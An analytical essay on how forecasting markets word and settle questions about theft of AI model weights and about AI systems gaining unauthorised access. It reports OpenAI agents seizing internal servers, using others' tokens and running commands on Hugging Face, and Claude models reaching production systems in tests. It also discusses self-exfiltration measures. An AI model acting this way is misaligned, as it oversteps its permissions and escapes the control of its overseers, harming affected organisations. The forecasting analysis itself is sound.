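The title of AdamK's market refers to weights "compromised in a cyberattack", but the criteria require a developer to believe its weights "were stolen". If an intruder planted a backdoor in GPT and copied nothing, most people would call the weights compromised, yet the market would settle as no. The criteria take precedence, but some traders probably read only the title, which could push the price up.

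Adding "or leaked" to the question, as Metaculus does, matters because forecasters have at least one past leak to base an estimate on, the one RAND counted in 2024, but no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights.

A question about leaks also has to exclude deliberate release by the developer. Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, about a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins, required the weights to reach the public "through unauthorized channels". A researcher who was allowed to hold the weights but posted them without permission would presumably have met that condition without hacking anything.

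The easiest way to define the model in a forecast question is to name it. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available...* (2022), which opened in May 2022, was about a leak or hack of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta was sharing only with selected researchers. It settled as no at the start of 2023, when the forecast of its 57 participants was 1 per cent. Llama, another Meta model, leaked later that year. A question about one named model is easy to settle, but the result is weak evidence of how well the developer protects its other models.

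Other writers set a threshold for the computing used in training. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...* pairs years with amounts, such as "10e26" calculations for 2026. In standard computer notation, 10e26 means 10 × 10^26, or 10^27, but many readers will take it to mean 10^26. A stolen model that took 3 × 10^26 calculations to train would exceed 10^26 but not 10^27.

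Low wrote the threshold out as more than 10^26 calculations and applied it to the stolen model itself. The developer must also have annual revenue above $500 million, including its parent company's. He took both figures from California's SB 53. Because developers often don't publish how much computing they used, his criteria allow outside estimates. If those estimates aren't good enough, the question settles as ambiguous, even if everybody agrees the theft took place.

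AdamK avoided this problem by listing four developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and OpenAI. Anyone can check the list, but it leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer, and it will miss any company that catches up later. It also leaves unclear whether stealing a copy stored by another company counts. If someone stole Claude from Amazon's servers, people could argue about whether Anthropic had "suffered a cyberattack".

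### How complete must the copy be?

AdamK's criteria mention only "the weights", so traders would have to argue about whether an intruder who took half the files met them. Low's criteria require either a model's complete trained weights or a checkpoint from at least 70 per cent of the way through training.

The 70 per cent rule is hard to apply during training. Suppose Norwell plans to train the next version of Tern on 20 trillion tokens, and a thief copies the checkpoint at 14 trillion, which is 70 per cent. If Norwell then extends the run to 25 trillion, the stolen checkpoint is only 56 per cent of the way through, although its weights haven't changed.

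Low's criteria also state the rule in two ways. The first requires 70 per cent, but a later clause accepts 70 per cent "or frontier capabilities". A checkpoint taken at 56 per cent that already outperformed every released model would qualify only under the later clause.

### Whose word is enough?

In Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked?*, the weights count as leaked only if someone posts them online where others can download them. A security researcher's demonstration of a leak isn't enough. Anyone can check whether the weights have been posted, but the test misses any theft in which the copy is kept private.

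AdamK's test requires less proof, but only the developer can provide it. It is enough for the developer to say that it believes someone stole its weights. If the FBI announced the theft of an OpenAI model and OpenAI refused to comment, the market would settle as no.

Low accepts three kinds of source. A statement from a suitable government is enough, as are sanctions or criminal charges that cite the theft. Evidence can also come from the victim or a major security firm, but a major news outlet must corroborate the firm's evidence. An investigation by journalists counts if it has several independent sources, technical details and people speaking on the record. But a denial by the victim "weighs heavily against" settling as yes. If American prosecutors charged Russian hackers with stealing a model and its developer denied the theft, the criteria don't determine whether the charges or the denial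 matters more.

Developers have little reason to announce a theft, and in many cases no American law on AI would make them. A state that commits a theft also has good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee pointed out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that revealing a theft could lead developers to tighten their security, so the attackers might get only one chance. He added that they might well get many chances, because security is hard.

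A question also needs a rule for how it settles if no information is published. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus questions that are annulled, because nobody can settle them as yes or no, at about 8 per cent. They estimated about 4 per cent for questions that their own system wrote. A human forecaster checked 100 of the system's questions and found that three needed annulment, all because the data were unavailable. In two of those cases, the sources named in the question didn't publish the data at all. A question on whether a theft happened has the same weakness, since developers don't regularly publish statements that their weights are safe. Asking whether somebody announced a theft avoids this problem, because the question can settle as no if nobody does.

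### Attribution and dates

To count in Low's market, a theft must involve a sophisticated attack, and the source must identify the thieves as Russian. "State-sponsored actors" isn't specific enough. An insider counts only if he acted for Russian interests, and an operation that another country disguised as Russian doesn't count.

Public attribution can be much easier to get than proof. In September 2026, OpenAI linked a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). A question on whether OpenAI would publicly blame people associated with Moonshot would settle as yes on that statement, but a question on whether they ran the campaign would need evidence that outsiders can't see.

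Each question also has up to three dates: those of the theft, the announcement and the deadline. AdamK counts only attacks that took place after he created the market, so a 2022 theft that the developer revealed this year would not count. Low accepts an earlier theft if someone attributes it in time.

The deadline alone can change a forecast from a near-certain no to a likely yes. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access...* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024 with a deadline at the end of that month. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 5 per cent, and it settled as no. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access...* stood at 88 per cent in April 2025 because the deadline in its title was 2033. One user noticed that the market closes in 2030, so if the first report came in 2031, the title would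 support a yes after trading had ended.

### From a theft to an announced theft

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone steals a leading developer's weights next year. If a theft happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer detects it, and if it detects the theft, a 50 per cent chance that it tells the public. The chance of an announced theft is:

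0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09, or 9 per cent

So the same person could, without contradiction, answer 30 per cent to "Will someone steal the weights?" and 9 per cent to "Will the developer announce a theft?"

Somebody may have stolen the weights even if the question settles as no. In this example, the chance of an unannounced theft is 30 − 9 = 21 per cent, and the chance of no announcement is 91 per cent. After a year without an announcement, the chance that somebody had stolen the weights would still be 21 ÷ 91, or 23 per cent.

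The deadline lowers the figure further. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the year and an announcement takes four months, the developer won't announce a theft that happens in September or later until after the deadline. That leaves two-thirds of the 9 per cent, or 6 per cent.

A forecaster might give theft a 30 per cent chance, tampering 10 per cent and unauthorised use 80 per cent. If the three events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.126, so the chance of "any compromise" is about 87 per cent. If theft and tampering happen only alongside unauthorised use, the chance of "any compromise" is 80 per cent.

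| Question | Chance in the example |
|---|---|
| Does someone steal the weights? | 30% |
| Does the developer announce a theft, however late? | 9% |
| Does it do so within the year, if announcing takes four months? | 6% |
| Does any compromise occur, if the rarer events come only with unauthorised use? | 80% |
| Does any compromise occur, if the three are independent? | 87% |

A headline writer could fairly call any of these probabilities the chance that someone hacks a leading AI model next year. The highest is more than 14 times the lowest, even though they all rest on the same beliefs about what intruders will do. The broad question is nearly useless as a warning about theft, because unauthorised use accounts for almost all of its probability.

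### How AI 2027 separates the events

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes very rapid AI progress and a race between an American and a Chinese company. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), has a separate measure for each of four events instead of forecasting "hacking" as a single event.

| Event | Measure |
|---|---|
| Weight theft | Whether a company has a 95% chance of stopping a given class of attacker from taking a leading model's weights within two months |
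| Theft of research secrets | Whether it has a 95% chance of keeping the leak to 1 kilobyte of the month's most important 10 kilobytes |
| Sabotage | The share of a rival's research speed-up that the attacker prevents |
| Self-exfiltration | Whether a model puts a copy of itself on any storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay |

Dean used RAND's five classes of attacker. Under the sabotage measure, if AI would have made a company's research 27.8 times faster but an attacker holds it to 25 times, the slowdown is 10 per cent. This measure covers more than tampering with a model, since an attacker could also cause the slowdown by knocking out computers.

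Dean's test for self-exfiltration depends on whether a model leaves the building, not on whether it escapes control. If Tern copied itself from one Norwell data centre to another without permission, it would meet his test, even though Norwell could still delete the copy. A forecasting question about self-exfiltration should specify whether the model must leave the building or escape control.

Separating weights from secrets makes sense because they differ so much in size. Dean wrote that a thief needs around a million times less bandwidth to steal the secrets, but he gave the amounts as 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, a ratio of about 2 billion. The correction strengthens his argument that secrets are harder to protect. His appendix also contains a mistake. It puts a leading model at 4 terabytes in December 2025 and the speed a thief needs at 1 terabyte a month, but at that speed the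 theft would take four months instead of two.

The supplement also reports polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents, or 78 per cent, agreed that a state would "most likely" steal a leading US model's weights before 2030. That figure is the share of respondents who thought theft more likely than not, rather than an estimate of its probability. All 21 might have put the chance at 60 per cent. People who attend such workshops may also worry about theft more than other experts do.

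In a smaller poll in January 2025, ten people gave a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state carried out a theft in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Even then, the government might not tell the public. In Dean's scenario, China steals the weights early in 2027 and the government finds out within a month. Even if this happened, AdamK's market would settle as no, because the theft would come after the market's deadline.

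### Settling the events of April and July 2026

The April access to Claude Mythos Preview shouldn't settle any of these questions as yes. The people in the online forum got answers from Mythos, not its weights, so the event doesn't count as a yes for the questions on theft. It also doesn't count for the questions on what an AI system might do by itself, because people gained the access.

The July breach of Hugging Face is harder to settle. It doesn't count for the three forecasts about stolen weights, because OpenAI's accounts of what its agents took don't mention weights. But the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported that they obtained login tokens for a service that stores secrets and opened connections that may have exposed part of the system to the internet. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of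 the models involved. The lockdown isn't evidence that a copy got out, because a developer would lock down weights after a theft but also to stop anybody from running the models.

In September 2026, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* put the chance that someone would confirm a theft of OpenAI's weights at 7 per cent. This is different from the chance that the agents took them, because a theft could go unconfirmed. As Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the independent investigators looked only at 7 to 13 July, so their report can't rule out a theft on the 19th.

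The word "swarm" could also lead to disputes. OpenAI treated the attacks on its own systems as separate from the Hugging Face breach and reported that a different model carried out one of the intrusions on 19 July. If that model had copied weights, people could reasonably disagree about whether "the swarm" had done it.

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated...* (2025) should settle as yes on the wording of its title, because the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers without permission. Few of its forecasters expected this so soon. In July 2025, their median date was 10 July 2028, and they gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 30 January 2027. By November 2025, the median had moved to 20 November 2028.

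But a question that asks "when" needs an exact date, and OpenAI's report offers several:

- On 13 May, an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face password token to look for a file.
- On 26 May, agents used such tokens to create a repository and host a program on Hugging Face.
- On 26 June, agents took over a package server inside OpenAI, outside their own test environment.
- On 11 July, agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

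The first date is right if using another person's token counts as unauthorised access, and the last is right if access means breaking into the servers. The public first learned on 21 July that AI agents from OpenAI were responsible, so that date would be right for a question about the first *report*.

OpenAI's agents may not have been first either. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) described three incidents in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems during tests. In one, a model entered a production database. Anthropic started reviewing its old test records only after OpenAI's disclosure. If one of these incidents happened before 13 May, the question would have an earlier answer that nobody knew at the time.

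Manifold's question with the 2033 deadline adds the word "independently", which means acting without human guidance, according to its background text. OpenAI maintained that no human had directed the agents' actions, which should be enough for the question to resolve yes. Someone could object that people gave the agents a hacking task and switched off some safeguards, though no human chose the target.

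Two other markets have stricter wording. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk...* requires a "deployed" AI system. The model behind most of the breach was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, but the copies involved were running in a test. Whether the event counts depends on whether "deployed" describes the model or the copy. The market stood at 61 per cent with only three traders.

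Manifold's *(AI virus) When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against...* counts an AI that spreads to new hardware to gain computing power or avoid being switched off. The July breach doesn't count, because the models stayed on OpenAI's machines. The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, but it contained no neural network. The market also requires evidence that is "compelling (to me)", so traders have to predict its author's judgement as well as the event.

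In this table, "no" means that the event doesn't settle the question as yes, not that the question has closed.

| Question | Mythos, April | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked weights (Metaculus) | No | No |
| A listed developer announces a theft (Manifold) | No | No |
| A source attributes a theft to Russians (Manifold) | No | No |
| Someone confirms that the swarm took OpenAI's weights (Metaculus) | Not relevant | Not so far |
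| An AI gains access to outside systems (Metaculus) | No | Yes, but the date is disputable |
| An AI does so independently (Manifold) | No | Probably |
| A deployed AI reaches restricted systems (Manifold) | No | Doubtful |
| An AI spreads to new hardware (Manifold) | No | No |

AdamK's market has less than four weeks left, and no announcement so far meets its criteria.

### A model question

A question about theft could avoid most of these problems with the following title and rules.

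*Will a developer or a government announce by 30 June 2029 that someone stole closed weights from a leading AI developer in 2027 or 2028?*

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Effect | A copy of the weights left the control of the developer, or of a company storing them for it, without the developer's permission. The thief may be an outsider, an insider or an AI model. Access without copying, tampering and distillation don't count. Nor does a leak by someone who had received a copy for their own use. |
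| Model | Any general-purpose model whose weights the developer had not published, if it released the model in the two years before the theft or had not yet released it. |
| Developer | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, or a company that has taken over its AI work. |
| Completeness | Enough of the weights to run the model, at any stage of training. A compressed copy counts. If the announcement calls the copy partial, it must also state that someone made it work or could do so. |
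| Proof | The announcement must state that someone copied, took, stole or exfiltrated the weights. "Accessed" and "affected" are not enough. |
| Disclosure | The developer, the company storing the weights or a national government must make the announcement. Criminal charges count. If the developer denies a government's statement, the statement still counts unless the government withdraws it by the deadline. |
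| Attribution | Nobody needs to name the thief. |
| Dates | The copy must leave in 2027 or 2028, and the announcement must come by 30 June 2029. The announcement's best estimate decides the date of the theft. |
| Silence | Without a qualifying announcement by the deadline, the question settles as no. |

The title mentions the announcement so that readers shouldn't mistake the forecast for the chance of a theft. The extra six months give thefts late in 2028 time to be announced. The rule about release dates replaces a threshold for computing power, which outsiders often can't check and which could exclude a very capable model trained with little computing power.

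These rules have drawbacks. The list of developers may look dated by 2028. Excluding news reports makes the question easier to settle, but a theft revealed only by journalists would not count. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach through news reports. Anyone interested in tampering or unauthorised use would need a separate question for each.

We can test the wording on two real events and an invented one. The real events happened before 2027, so the dates would exclude them, but the other rules should still give clear answers.

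The first is the distillation campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators got its models to reproduce reasoning that users normally can't see. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or compromise a database. A question about whether a model was "compromised" might have led to a long argument, especially since CyberScoop's headline described an "encryption bypass". Under these rules the answer is no, because no weights left OpenAI's control.

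Fireworks AI is a harder case because it hosts models for other companies and said only that its early October breach had "affected" customers' incomplete models. The rules cover unfinished models and weights that another company stores for a developer. But the customer would have to be on the list, and "affected" doesn't establish that anyone took a copy. The question would settle as no unless the customer, Fireworks or a government announced by the deadline that someone had taken the weights.

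For the last test, suppose Norwell is on the list. In December 2028, a contractor takes 38 of the 40 files that hold Tern's weights. Norwell says nothing. In April 2029, American prosecutors charge the contractor with stealing the weights, and allege that he repaired the missing parts and sold access to the result. Norwell denies that the contractor ever had a working copy.

The question settles as yes because the charges count as a government announcement, describe a working copy, and come before the deadline. Under AdamK's wording, the answer would be no because Norwell never disclosed a theft. It would also be no under a rule that required the announcement by the end of 2028. If a jury acquitted the contractor in 2030, the answer would still be yes, even though there might never have been a theft.
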